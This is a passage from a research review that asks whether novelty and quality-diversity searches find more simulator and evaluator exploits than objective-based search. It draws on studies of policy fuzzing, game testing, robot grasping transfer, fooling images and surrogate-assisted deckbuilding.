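Every method had the same budget of 5,000 tests per run and ten runs per task. The table gives the median number of distinct faults relative to random testing.

| Task | MDPFuzz | Novelty search | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +17% | +56% | +30% |
| Lunar Lander | about the same | up to +152% | up to +206% |
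| Taxi | −27% | −23% | up to +12% |

Novelty search therefore found more faults than random testing on two tasks and fewer on the third. Its results also varied a lot from run to run and depended heavily on the descriptor. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors on Bipedal Walker, novelty search found from about 20 per cent fewer faults than random testing to about 90 per cent more. MAP-Elites found at least 11.5 per cent more faults than random testing with all four pairs.

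The study counts faults as distinct if they begin from different starting situations, so two nearly identical crashes can count twice. It also counted the cells of behaviour space that contained at least one failure. On that measure, only Lunar Lander showed a clear difference, with 189 per cent more cells for MAP-Elites and 138 per cent more for novelty search. But the final states of the failed landings were up to 30 per cent closer together than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then crashed into the same edge of the landscape, in which case many of the cells reflect the same weakness.

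The comparison also lacks a search that only tries to make the policy score badly. Random testing has no goal, and MDPFuzz and MAP-Elites both combine a score with some form of novelty. The results suggest that novelty can help find faults, but they don't show whether it works better than searching for bad scores alone.

### Switching the novelty rule off

MDPFuzz allows a more direct test because a tester can remove its novelty rule without changing anything else. The tool keeps a mutated situation for further mutation if the policy scored lower than before, or if the resulting sequence of states looked improbable given the sequences already seen. The second condition is the novelty rule, and without it the tool only searches for low scores. Pang and colleagues, who introduced MDPFuzz in 2022, ran both versions for twelve hours on four tasks and found more failures with the novelty rule.

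In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They found serious mistakes in the published code. On one task, for example, the tool stored the final state of each test instead of the initial one, and on Bipedal Walker about a fifth of mutations changed nothing. The only version without the novelty rule in that code still calculated the novelty estimates before ignoring them, which wasted computing time and put it at a disadvantage in any timed comparison. They wrote their own implementation, extended the comparison to seven tasks and tried different settings for the novelty rule. In most cases, the version without the rule found more faults.

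This is the best evidence here against a general advantage for novelty, because the two versions differ in only one rule. However, it is based on the total number of faults, and a search for low scores could reach a high total by crashing repeatedly in the same way.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the number and variety of crashes found by five testing methods and by random testing. They ran them all under the same settings on a simple car-on-a-hill task, Bipedal Walker and the detailed driving simulator CARLA. MDPFuzz found the most crashes. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a test early if it seems to be repeating earlier ones, tended to find more varied crashes. Random testing did better than many of the specialised methods, particularly on the simpler tasks.

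*Curiosity* in this literature usually means a reward for reaching situations that a neural network predicts badly, which tend to be unfamiliar ones. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) introduced CureFuzz, which works this way, and reported that it outperformed existing methods on four tasks and found a more diverse set of crashes. The later comparison by Kang and colleagues was less favourable to curiosity, because MDPFuzz found more crashes than CureFuzz.

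Testing a policy is very different from searching for simulator exploits. To make sure that a crash was the policy's fault, Kang and colleagues ran a second, highly reliable policy from the same starting situation and accepted the crash only if the second policy succeeded. If a physics bug made the task impossible for both policies, this check would discard the case, even though a study of faulty simulators would need such cases.

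### Bugs in games

Video game testing is more relevant to this question, because testers look for faults in the game world itself. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, can find such faults with or without a reward for exploration. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a user-defined reward, and the agents found exploits and bugs in several types of game. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) instead used curiosity to make agents visit as much of a game as possible, regardless of the game's score.

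Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, compared rewards for curiosity and imitation in a world with known bugs. They built a three-dimensional world about 500 metres square and planted bugs in it, such as walls with no collision detection and a glitch that allowed endless jumping. Agents had to reach four hard-to-reach areas, and received a reward when they got there. One group also received a reward for curiosity, another for imitating human demonstrations, and a third for a fixed mixture of both. In the researchers' own method, CCPT, the balance between curiosity and imitation changed from one attempt to the next.

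Imitation alone found 1 bug, the fixed mixture 7, curiosity alone 10 and CCPT 13. These are counts of separate bugs, so they are more informative than totals of failed tests. In at least one case, an agent learned to exploit the game's physics, deliberately using the endless-jump glitch to get over a wall. But no group in the comparison received only the reward for reaching the goal. Imitation is a poor substitute, since copying a human's intended route tends to keep an agent away from bugs. Sestini and colleagues expected that an agent with only the goal reward would rarely reach the goal, and would keep to one route if it did. They list one total for each method, with no measure of variation between runs, and the results table does not give training times.

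Curiosity alone covered the most states, about 2.4 million compared with 1.9 million for CCPT, but found fewer bugs. Coverage is therefore an unreliable proxy for bugs found, which limits what one can conclude from studies that measure only coverage. For instance, *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* showed that novelty helped its tests run more of a game's code, but left fault detection to future work.

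Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) compared curiosity with novelty search and MAP-Elites in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, but they did not count bugs either. Their version of curiosity adds up the prediction errors over a whole run, and in three mazes it led robots to almost all the possible final positions. A curiosity reward could register a robot slipping through a wall even if the robot stops at an ordinary spot, because passing through a wall is hard to predict from earlier runs. Curiosity might therefore favour shortcut bugs that novelty search ignores, at least until the network has learned to predict them.

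### Two strategies or ten

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), a study from the games company Electronic Arts, compares a plain objective with the same objective under a diversity rule. The researchers looked for ways to exploit the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of an ice hockey game. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which received a reward for scoring and smaller rewards for getting the puck near the goal and for taking promising shots.

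The baseline was 20 repeats of this training, each from a different random starting point. These searches for a high score produced two strategies. Nine runs ended with one kind of shot and eleven with another, each from much the same place on the ice.

Their alternative, called RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a strategy that resembles an earlier one. Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 metres of each other. Ten rounds of training produced ten strategies, including the two that the baseline had found. When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in the same outdated version. They did not reveal which six, but the baseline found only two strategies, so it can have found at most two exploits.

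Fuchs and colleagues did not match the computing time of RAID and the baseline. Ten rounds of RAID took 14 hours on one computer. The 20 baseline runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, or between about 8 and 48 hours in total. The baseline may therefore have had less time than RAID or considerably more. Even with more time, repeating the same search would probably have produced the same two shots. RAID also became less successful as it went on. In a longer run, 11 of the 30 rounds failed to reach even a 10 per cent scoring rate, most of them towards the end.

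The baseline's failure resembles Punch's experience with the carbon atoms. A search for a high score keeps returning to the best exploit until someone repairs it, then moves on to the next. RAID moves on without a repair because it stops rewarding exploits it has already found. That is a good reason to expect a search that values diversity to find more distinct exploits. But RAID is closer to quality-diversity search than to novelty search, because a new strategy earns nothing unless it also scores goals. Most of what it found were weaknesses in a goalkeeper's behaviour, with no suggestion that the ice or the puck disobeyed the game's physics.

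The search did expose a fault in the researchers' own code. Some agents learned to score without shooting, but the program recorded strategies only when an agent took a shot. The diversity rule therefore failed to block those goals until Fuchs and colleagues corrected the program.

Other game-testing tools combine progress and exploration, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Wuji, a 2019 tool that combines evolution with reinforcement learning and found three previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed. In a later comparison on two games with planted bugs, *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports a detection rate of about 45.5 per cent for both Wuji and ReAct, an agent based on a language model, and about 18 per cent for human testers. *Bayesian Optimization-based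 Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) cautions that a buggy game can disrupt the training of curiosity-driven agents.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run novelty search and fitness-based search on the same faulty physics simulator, with equal budgets, and counted the exploits each found. Such an experiment would not be difficult to set up.

The experimenter would take a walking robot and a simulator with perhaps ten known faults that can be switched on and off separately. They would run four searches: one that picks parents at random, one that rewards distance walked, novelty search, and MAP-Elites. All four would use the same neural networks, mutations and number of simulations, as Lehman and Stanley's searches did in the maze. Novelty search varied greatly between runs in Mazouni and colleagues' work, so each search would need many repetitions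 and more than one descriptor.

The choice of faults could decide the result. Faults that throw the robot forwards would favour searches that reward distance, while faults that throw it backwards would help only searches that reward novelty. An experiment could avoid this by using an old release of a physics engine with faults that its developers have since repaired, because nobody would have picked those faults to suit either kind of search.

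To identify the exploits, the experimenter would re-run every tested controller with one fault switched off at a time. If the robot's outcome changes, the controller probably relied on that fault. But walking is sensitive to small disturbances, so even a harmless change in rounding might make a robot fall. The experimenter would also need to re-run each controller with harmless changes, and only a much larger difference than those cause would count as evidence of an exploit. The same records would also give the number of distinct bugs, the share of the archive that exploits them and the share of all simulations that do. The two kinds of search can rank differently on these measures.

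The searches may also find bugs that nobody knew about. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) offers a way to score these. Its agents look for planted bugs without access to the game's code, and a separate language model checks each report against the code, a recording of the play and the list of planted bugs. An agent gets separate credit for a confirmed bug that is not on the list.

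The fitness-based search should run in two versions. In one, it would restart, like the 20 baseline runs in the hockey study. In the other, the experimenter would switch off each fault as soon as the search had exploited it and then let the search continue, as a developer with a bug list would. If the second version found as many faults as novelty search, the advantage of novelty search would be that the developer doesn't have to stop to make repairs, not that it finds bugs a fitness-based search can't.

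## How many behaviours in a simulated archive work on a real robot?

There is no direct count of exploits, so the next best evidence comes from running simulated archives on physical robots. An exploit by definition fails on a real robot, so the share of an archive's behaviours that fail is an upper limit on the share that rely on faulty physics. Most of this evidence is on grasping, where a search can produce thousands of ways to pick up one object.

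### Seven thousand grasps on three robots

Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, tested 7,183 grasps from simulated archives on real robots. Each grasp was a complete movement in which an arm reaches for an object, closes its gripper and holds on. All of them had worked in PyBullet, the physics simulator that produced them.

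Three search methods supplied the grasps. Two, NSMBS and DC-NSMBS, look for diverse grasps and record only whether each one held. The third, ME-scs, is a variant of MAP-Elites that also favours stable grasps and low energy use. Each search simulated 400,000 interactions between a robot and an object.

The researchers then rebuilt the simulated scene on a table, placed the object as accurately as they could, and had the robot replay the movement without correcting it along the way. They counted a grasp as successful if the object stayed in the gripper when they disturbed it. They used 32 household objects and three robots: a Baxter with a two-finger gripper (6,815 grasps), a UR5 arm with a Schunk robotic hand (191) and a Franka Research 3 arm with a two-finger gripper (177).

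Overall, 34 per cent of the grasps worked.

| Split by | Group | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Method | NSMBS | 31% |
| Method | DC-NSMBS | 33% |
| Method | ME-scs | 41% |
| Robot | Baxter | 33% |
| Robot | UR5 with Schunk hand | 38% |
| Robot | Franka | 44% |
| Object | small | 38% |
| Object | medium | 44% |
| Object | large | 29% |

ME-scs, the method that rewarded quality as well as diversity, did best, by 8 to 10 percentage points. That makes sense, because a grasp that is stable in simulation has some margin for error. But part of the method's lead could come from the choice of robot. All the Franka trials seem to have used ME-scs, since the 44 per cent reported for the Franka arm appears later in the paper as the rate for randomly chosen ME-scs grasps.

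The differences between robots are also hard to interpret. The UR5 and the Franka were each tested on fewer than 200 grasps, so their rates could easily be off by 7 percentage points in either direction. Huber and colleagues add that the Baxter's rate is too low for a fair comparison, because they had time to test it on more of the difficult objects.

### What went wrong on the real robots

Huber and colleagues identified five common causes of failure:

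- **Friction.** The simulator used one set of friction coefficients for each whole object, although real objects often combine several textures. Some grasps that held in simulation slipped in reality.
- **Contact.** Errors in the collision model let the gripper push into part of an object and lift it from inside.
- **Mass distribution.** The simulator only roughly approximated where an object's weight lies. In one case, the robot pressed on the side of an object so that it rose off the table, then caught it in the air.
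- **Shape.** The three-dimensional model of a padlock included material that the real padlock lacks, and the search found grasps that held on to it.
- **Fragility.** The simulator gave exactly the same result every time, so a grasp could enter the archive even if it worked only under perfect conditions.

They also mention inaccurate motor models, noise in the joints and sensors, and a cable on the Schunk hand that got in the way of some movements. Softer objects gradually changed shape as the grippers handled them and so matched their simulated models less and less.

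The contact failures are the clearest simulator exploits. Allowing a gripper inside a solid object is the same kind of error as allowing soft robots to sink into the ground, as Cheney's simulator did. The mid-air catch also depends on wrong physics. The padlock grasps depend on an error in the data given to the simulator, and would disappear if the model were corrected. The cable failure was not an exploit, since the grasp might have worked on a robot with tidier wiring.

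### Why 66 per cent is not an exploit rate

Huber and colleagues illustrate the causes with examples but don't count how many failures each explains, so the exploit rate could be anywhere from just above zero to 66 per cent. The rate also depends on how strictly one applies the definition. A grasp that slips because the simulated surface was slightly too rough depends on an error in the physics, but few people would compare it to lifting an object from inside.

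Small calibration errors can make most behaviours fail even when no exploit is involved. In *From exploration to control*, Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2019) used quality-diversity search to find thousands of ways for a simulated Baxter robot to throw a ball to different places. They then miscalibrated the simulator by turning two shoulder joints by about 3 degrees and making the gripper open 50 milliseconds late. Of the 11,600 throws in the archive, 9,331 (80 per cent) missed their expected landing point by more than 5 centimetres. The physics code was unchanged, so these failures came entirely from the small errors in the robot's joints and timing.

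The same archive did well on the real Baxter, where 46 of 50 throws landed in a basket and the other four did so after one correction. This is probably partly because throwing depends much less on contact than grasping does. Once the ball leaves the gripper, its path depends mainly on gravity, which is easy to simulate. A transfer rate also depends on how much error the task allows, not only on the simulator's accuracy. The basket was 28 centimetres wide, so a throw with the miscalibrated simulator's average error of 11.3 centimetres could still have landed in it.

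The lack of a control group in the grasping study also weakens the argument about novelty. Huber and colleagues neither ran a search that rewarded only grasp quality nor deployed randomly sampled grasps. If two-thirds of such grasps had also failed, the failures would reflect PyBullet and the difficulty of grasping rather than the search for diversity.

A control that uses only an objective may be difficult to run, because it can fail to find any grasps. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* includes a plain genetic algorithm as a baseline. It found no successful grasps in five attempts at picking up a simulated mug, while the paper's quality-diversity method found about 400 on average. Random sampling would be a more practical control, since it finds some grasps if it starts from sensible gripper positions.

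The grasping study also tested only grasps that worked in simulation, and measured how many failed in reality. Some grasps that failed in PyBullet might have worked on the real robot, but the study didn't test them.

### Using noise to filter an archive

Real-world tests of every grasp are slow, so Huber and colleagues looked for a way to predict which ones would work. They used domain randomisation, which means repeating a simulation with small random changes. Their score for a grasp τ is the share of noisy repeats in which it succeeds:

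f(τ) = (1/N) Σ s(τᵢ), summed over i = 1 to N

Here s(τᵢ) is 1 if the grasp holds in the i-th repeat and 0 if it doesn't, and N is 100. The score had four versions, which moved the object, added noise to the robot's joints, varied the friction, or did all three at once.

The noise in the object's position had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, matching the error of the vision system. A grasp that tolerates errors of up to 5 millimetres either way along one axis, and any error along the other two, would hold in about 68 of the 100 repeats. If the 5-millimetre limit applied along all three axes, it would hold in only about 31.

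All four scores correlated only weakly with success on the real robots, with an average of r = 0.27. Squaring that suggests that a score accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The correlation is weak partly because each attempt either works or fails, so even a grasp with a true success rate of 70 per cent will sometimes fail.

A weak correlation can still be useful when an archive is large and the robot needs only a few good grasps. On the Franka arm, the researchers compared several ways of choosing from the archive:

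| Grasps tried on the Franka arm | Share that worked |
|---|---|
| The five least robust to noise | 38% |
| Random picks | 44% |
| The five most robust to noise | 60% |
| The five most robust after further optimisation | 84% |

The further optimisation was a second run of MAP-Elites, which started from the successful grasps of the first run and used the noise score as its fitness. It still searched for different grasps, but each cell now kept the grasp that succeeded under the most disturbances.

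The five grasps with the lowest robustness scores still worked 38 per cent of the time on the real robot, only slightly less often than grasps picked at random. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a grasp exploits the simulator, and a strict filter would discard many grasps that work.

A behaviour can score highly under domain randomisation and still be an exploit, because randomisation changes the simulator's settings but not its code. If the collision code lets a gripper enter an object in all 100 repeats, the grasp can get a perfect score. The method catches exploits that need exact conditions but may miss those that work under many conditions. The second kind is more worrying for novelty search, which favours parents whose mutated copies keep producing new outcomes.

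The noise scores separated good grasps from bad ones more reliably on the Schunk hand than on the two-finger grippers. Huber and colleagues suspect that PyBullet's contact model makes it too easy for a grasp to succeed when two fingers press from opposite sides. None of their four kinds of noise varied the contact model, so a grasp could score well on all four and still depend on that model.

The friction values left another gap. The original simulation used coefficients of 0.1 for spinning friction and 0.01 for rolling friction, and the noisy repeats drew values from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.01 to 0.04, respectively. Because the repeats never lowered either kind of friction, the filter couldn't show whether the original values were too high.

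Optimising for the noise score could in principle make transfer worse by selecting exploits that work in every noisy repeat. The rise from 44 to 84 per cent suggests that this was not a major problem on the Franka arm, but the same may not hold for a simulator with a more serious collision bug.

### Using an archive to find the simulator's faults

Huber and colleagues also suggest using the exploits to improve the simulator. A quality-diversity search is good at finding solutions that take advantage of a simulator's weaknesses. Roboticists could run one, use the noise scores to pick out the most fragile solutions, and work out what those solutions depend on. Fixing the simulator accordingly would make the next archive more reliable.

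Adding noise could work well for errors such as a badly placed centre of mass, if the noise includes changes to the mass distribution. The researchers think that kind of noise would be particularly informative, but they say that making it resemble real dynamics is an open problem.

A search for fragile solutions would miss bugs that grasps can exploit reliably. A developer could look for these bugs by examining grasps that succeed in nearly all the noisy simulated repeats but fail on the robot. Noise in the object's position or in the joints is unlikely to explain such a failure, so an error in the simulator's code or models is more likely.

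### Higher rates since 2023, for selected grasps

The same group reported better results a year later in *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (Huber, Hélénon and colleagues, 2024). They searched only for the gripper's position and orientation, and left the arm's movement to separate planning software. When they tried the best grasps on real hardware, 95 per cent worked with the Franka's two-finger Panda gripper and 72 per cent with the four-fingered Allegro hand.

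Two changes probably kept out some of the earlier failures. First, the simulator discarded any grasp in which the gripper overlapped the object before closing, which removed one way for the gripper to get inside the object. Second, the fitness score measured robustness. Each grasp was repeated 100 times with noise and shaken twice each time, for a maximum score of 200. The researchers ranked the grasps by this score, discarded those that would hit the table, and deployed the best of the rest.

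The 95 per cent therefore covers a selection of the best grasps on four objects: a bowl, a mug, a bottle of bleach cleanser and a power drill. It isn't comparable with the 34 per cent from the earlier study, which covers grasps of all qualities on 32 objects. The 84 per cent for the most robust grasps on the Franka arm is a closer comparison, though the task had changed.

The Allegro hand's result depended heavily on the choice of objects. Every attempt with the bowl, mug and bleach bottle succeeded, so all the failures came from the drill. The overall success rate was below 75 per cent, so the drill must have accounted for more than a quarter of the attempts. Most of the failed grips used only two fingers and were too weak to lift it. Huber and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the forces in simulation and those on the real hand. Noise in the object's position and friction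 would not have revealed that mismatch.

The simulation experiments compared quality-diversity search with random sampling, but the real-robot tests used only grasps from the quality-diversity search. As in 2023, there is still no control that tests randomly sampled grasps on a real robot.

*Dexonomy* (2025) generates grasps for robotic hands from human-annotated templates, without quality-diversity search, and uses them to train a model that proposes grasps for new objects. The model's grasps worked 82.3 per cent of the time on a real robot. The hands, objects and selection of grasps differ too much from those in quality-diversity studies to show which approach transfers better, but the result suggests that a high success rate doesn't depend on a diverse archive.

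Filtering can also remove so many entries that an archive no longer offers the choice of behaviours it was built to provide. In *DexEvolve*, Zurbrügg, Cramariuc and Hutter (2026) describe this problem for grasps that come from simplified formulas instead of a full simulation. Many of these grasps are physically impossible, and removing them with an accurate simulator leaves far fewer, with much less variety. The researchers instead use evolution to repair the grasps.

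The figures for unselected archives date from 2023, and much of the newer work doesn't measure the same thing. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* produced very large archives, including one with about 85,500 ways to push a mug, but only in simulation, and it leaves a thorough test of transfer to future work. Its search starts the gripper within a 20-centimetre cube around the object, a size chosen partly to limit how often the gripper starts inside the object.

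*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports that skills learned in simulation transferred successfully to a physical four-legged robot. The method, unsupervised skill discovery, is related to quality-diversity search but does not necessarily produce the same kind of archive.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to the test scenes instead of the robot's behaviour. The robot's controller is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers run up to 832 simulated attempts in these scenes, retrain the network on the successful ones, and test it on a real arm with 20 trials per task. This use of diversity is promising because a network that must handle many scenes can't rely on the details of one. But the real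 trials test only a single retrained network, so they don't measure what share of an archive works on a real robot.

### Real trials during the search

Another way to deal with exploits is to test some candidate controllers on the real robot during the search. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed this idea as the *transferability approach* in 2012. It measures how much a controller's behaviour differs between the robot and the simulation, and steers the search towards controllers that behave similarly in both.

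Trials on the real robot supply information that the descriptor lacks. One trial of the controller that produced the 100-metre throw in simulation would leave the robot near its starting point, and the search could then avoid similar controllers.

Testing every candidate on a real robot would take too long. If each real grasp took a minute, including putting the object back, the 400,000 interactions behind one of Huber's archives would take more than nine months of continuous work. During a search, researchers can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the candidates and have to guess about the rest. They could miss an exploit that resembles none of the tested candidates.

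Kim and colleagues considered real trials of this kind for their throwing archive but decided against them to keep the search simple. They instead assumed that most of the simulated behaviours were realistic and needed only small corrections. They also pointed out that a search favouring controllers that already transfer well leaves the rest unused, though a small adjustment could fix some of them.

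Their method makes that adjustment after the search. If a real throw lands short, the robot uses similar throws in the archive to estimate how each joint affects the landing point, then changes its movement to correct the error. In the miscalibrated simulator, this repaired 719 of 811 faulty throws within four attempts. Each trial also updated the predictions for similar throws. After 140 trials, the share of the archive with errors above 5 centimetres had fallen from 80 to 69 per cent, an average of more than nine corrected throws per trial.

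The method worked less well when the robot had to move a joystick, a task that depends on contact. A shoulder error a fifth as large put 720 of 1,000 movements more than 10 degrees off target, and the method repaired 226 of them. In 200 cases, the initial error was too large for it to handle.

Corrections of this sort can't make a true exploit work on a real robot. A throw that lands 10 centimetres short needs slightly more speed, but no small change to the movement will let a real gripper pass through the side of a mug. Kim and colleagues accept that such solutions are useless, so their method depends on there being few of them.

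### Archives learned without a physics simulator

The most thorough way to avoid simulator exploits is to run the search on a real robot. In 2023, Smith, Lim and colleagues built an archive of walking behaviours directly on a small four-legged robot in two hours, without human supervision (*Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*). They believe this was the first time anyone had run a quality-diversity algorithm on a physical robot without using simulations.

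The robot tried each behaviour for 5 seconds, and the descriptor was the robot's final position relative to where it started. A neural network learned from these trials to predict what a new controller would do, and the search used the predictions to choose safe and novel candidates. Only behaviours that the robot had performed could enter the main archive. When the robot strayed too far, it used behaviours from the archive to walk back.

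Without the walk back, the robot left the training area after about 100 trials on average, which ended the run. The walk back let the robot complete about 600 trials in two hours, and the resulting archive was varied enough for the robot to find its way through a maze.

An archive of this kind can't record a robot flying across the room because of a collision bug, but it can still contain misleading results. If the robot slips and ends up somewhere unusual, the search may store the controller as a new skill. Smith and colleagues partly guard against this by updating a controller's stored result when the robot reuses it to walk back. The new result is an average that gives 80 per cent of the weight to the latest attempt. Controllers that the robot never reuses keep their original result. A fault in the motion-capture system that tracks the robot could also record it metres from its true position,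 which would be an evaluation exploit rather than a simulator exploit.

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used a larger four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Their method, URSA, learned a repertoire of walking skills from 5 hours of real-world data. It can also derive its own descriptor from the robot's joint angles and body height. They then disabled joints or whole legs, and the robot tried different skills until it found one that worked. URSA outperformed the other methods in three of five kinds of real damage, though they tested only two training runs.

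URSA still needed researchers to define by hand which states were safe, and someone to carry the robot back when it left the training area. Running every skill on the real robot was impractical, so there is no figure for what share of the repertoire works.

Some behaviours in an archive may not work reliably on a real robot even if the robot learned in the real world. URSA stores descriptors that the robot reached at some moment, then trains a single network to reproduce any of them on request. When Grillotti and colleagues requested particular walking and turning speeds, the errors grew as the speeds got further from zero. They think the robot could reach some of those speeds for an instant but couldn't sustain them.

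## What happens when the evaluator is a learned model or a test program?

An evaluator can give a candidate the wrong score or descriptor even when the simulated physics has no errors. Feldt's overflow was a fault in one formula, and similar faults can occur in any evaluator, such as a neural network that labels pictures, a statistical model that predicts the result of a game, or a program that checks another program's output.

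As with physics bugs, an archive increases the number of evaluation errors that can help a candidate, because an error can place the candidate in a different cell as well as raise its score. If the archive has a thousand cells, a wrongly evaluated candidate might get into any of them.

### A thousand labels and a thousand misreadings

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures and scored them with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their version of MAP-Elites had one cell per class, which stored the picture that AlexNet had so far classified with the highest confidence as a member of that class. Each new picture replaced the stored picture in every class where it scored higher. AlexNet's output therefore determined both where a picture belonged and how good it was, with no independent check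 on either.

The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, and they tried two ways of encoding them. In the first, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.6 per cent, but 45 classes had an unrecognisable picture with at least 99 per cent confidence. The second encoding used a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Its median confidence reached 88.1 per cent in 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Most of these pictures were unrecognisable too, though they often contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control".

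Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates one class from another. It divides up the space of possible pictures, most of which look nothing like a photograph, so the region it labels baseball can be far larger than the region real baseballs occupy. AlexNet estimates p(y|X), the probability of label y given picture X, but not p(X), the probability of the picture itself. A model that estimated both could discount a confident label on a very improbable picture. They couldn't test this because the generative models of 2014 didn't scale to data like ImageNet, the photograph collection AlexNet was trained on.

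The classifier could be fooled without the archive. Nguyen and colleagues report, without showing the data, that evolving pictures for one class at a time gave the same result. They also used gradient ascent, which adjusts a picture step by step to raise one class's score, to produce mostly unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. MAP-Elites covered many classes with less computation, because a single run looked for a misreading in every class and a picture that failed in one class could succeed in another. Separate runs also found different pictures for the same class, so the classifier had many faults.

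Requiring several classifiers to agree only partly solved the problem. The researchers averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs, but after 4,000 generations evolution had still produced pictures with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent in 231 classes. An average that high requires at least 70 per cent confidence from every network. All three networks had learned from the same kind of photographs, which may be why they shared so many faults.

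The other repair was to add 9,000 fooling pictures to the training set as a new class and retrain the network. When the researchers evolved pictures against the retrained network, median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the network had partly learned to detect the encoding used to make the pictures, rather than what made them fooling. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred on a website with the same encoding, in the fooling class. (Filtering grasps by domain randomisation had a similar drawback, since many fragile grasps worked on the real robot.) Retraining didn't help with a simpler classifier for handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, evolution was still producing unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

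### Why did the Innovation Engine produce recognisable pictures?

The same three researchers also built the *Innovation Engine*, which combines an algorithm that collects diverse candidates with a neural network that evaluates them. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) describes the first version, which used MAP-Elites with the same 1,000 classes as niches, the coordinate-based encoding, and the classifier's confidence as fitness. Many of the pictures it produced resembled creative depictions of real objects.

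Almost exactly the same method produced the fooling images, so the algorithm can't explain most of the difference. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) also notes that the same team obtained both results, and claims that its own layered architecture is less likely to fool a network. Much of the difference seems to depend on which pictures one looks at and what counts as recognising them. The fooling paper lists several images, including a strawberry, a bagel and a digital clock, that people can recognise once they know the label.

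Confidence doesn't separate the good pictures from the bad ones, so keeping only the entries with the highest confidence would keep both kinds. The gallery that includes the strawberry has a mean confidence of 99.1 per cent, while the unrecognisable starfish and baseball both have at least 99.6 per cent.

The encoding matters more, because one that helps a search produce good candidates can also help it produce convincing bad ones. Lehman, Risi and Clune say that the coordinate-based encoding had given more interesting pictures than separate pixels did, presumably because it makes coherent shapes easy to reach. But it also made it easier to find pictures that scored high confidence without resembling what they were supposed to show.

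Their own study made the test harder. They evolved coloured three-dimensional objects, rendered each from six angles, and multiplied the six confidence values together. An object that scores 0.95 from five angles and 0.05 from the sixth has an average of 0.80 but a product of only about 0.04, so an object that looks right from most sides gets very little credit. In two long runs of 2.5 million evaluations each, 18 and 15 per cent of niches ended with an average confidence above 0.85. Part of the shortfall arose because detailed objects, such as one particular breed of dog, are hard to evolve.

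Even so, the search could use cues unrelated to the object. The researchers let the background colour evolve, because a classifier whose training images of fish nearly always show them in water may be more confident when the background is blue. Evolving the background significantly raised the classifier's confidence. Several high-scoring objects also consisted of multiple copies of the same thing, such as a cluster of bananas.

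To check whether people agreed with the classifier, Lehman, Risi and Clune asked 23 volunteers to rank sets of three images by their resemblance to a named category. The classifier had high confidence in that category for one image, moderate confidence in it for another, and high confidence in a different category for the third. The volunteers did not collectively prefer the image from the wrong category in any of the 20 sets. This is good evidence that confidence and resemblance often go together, but it's a lenient test of recognition. The 20 categories came from niches where evolution had reached high confidence, and the volunteers knew what to look for, so the picture with red stitching would probably have passed as a baseball.

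The researchers also 3D-printed five objects and photographed them for the classifier. It named the starfish correctly and called the mushroom a bolete, a kind of mushroom. The correct label was not its first choice for the other three. For example, it classed the hammerhead shark as a hammer.

### A model that replaces the game

Engineers often use a learned model as an evaluator because the proper test is slow. Such a *surrogate model* learns from past tests to predict the outcome of new ones, and the search can make thousands of predictions in the time one test takes.

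Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, used a learned model to design decks for the online card game Hearthstone. To evaluate a 30-card deck, they played 200 games with it in SabberStone, a fan-built simulator. Fitness was the average difference in health between the two players at the end of a game. The descriptors were the average number of turns in a game and cards in hand.

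The method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, MAP-Elites fills an archive using only the surrogate's predictions. In the outer loop, SabberStone simulates games with every deck in that archive. The true results go into a second archive, which holds the method's final output, and into the surrogate's training data. The surrogate then trains on the enlarged data, and the inner loop starts again with an empty archive.

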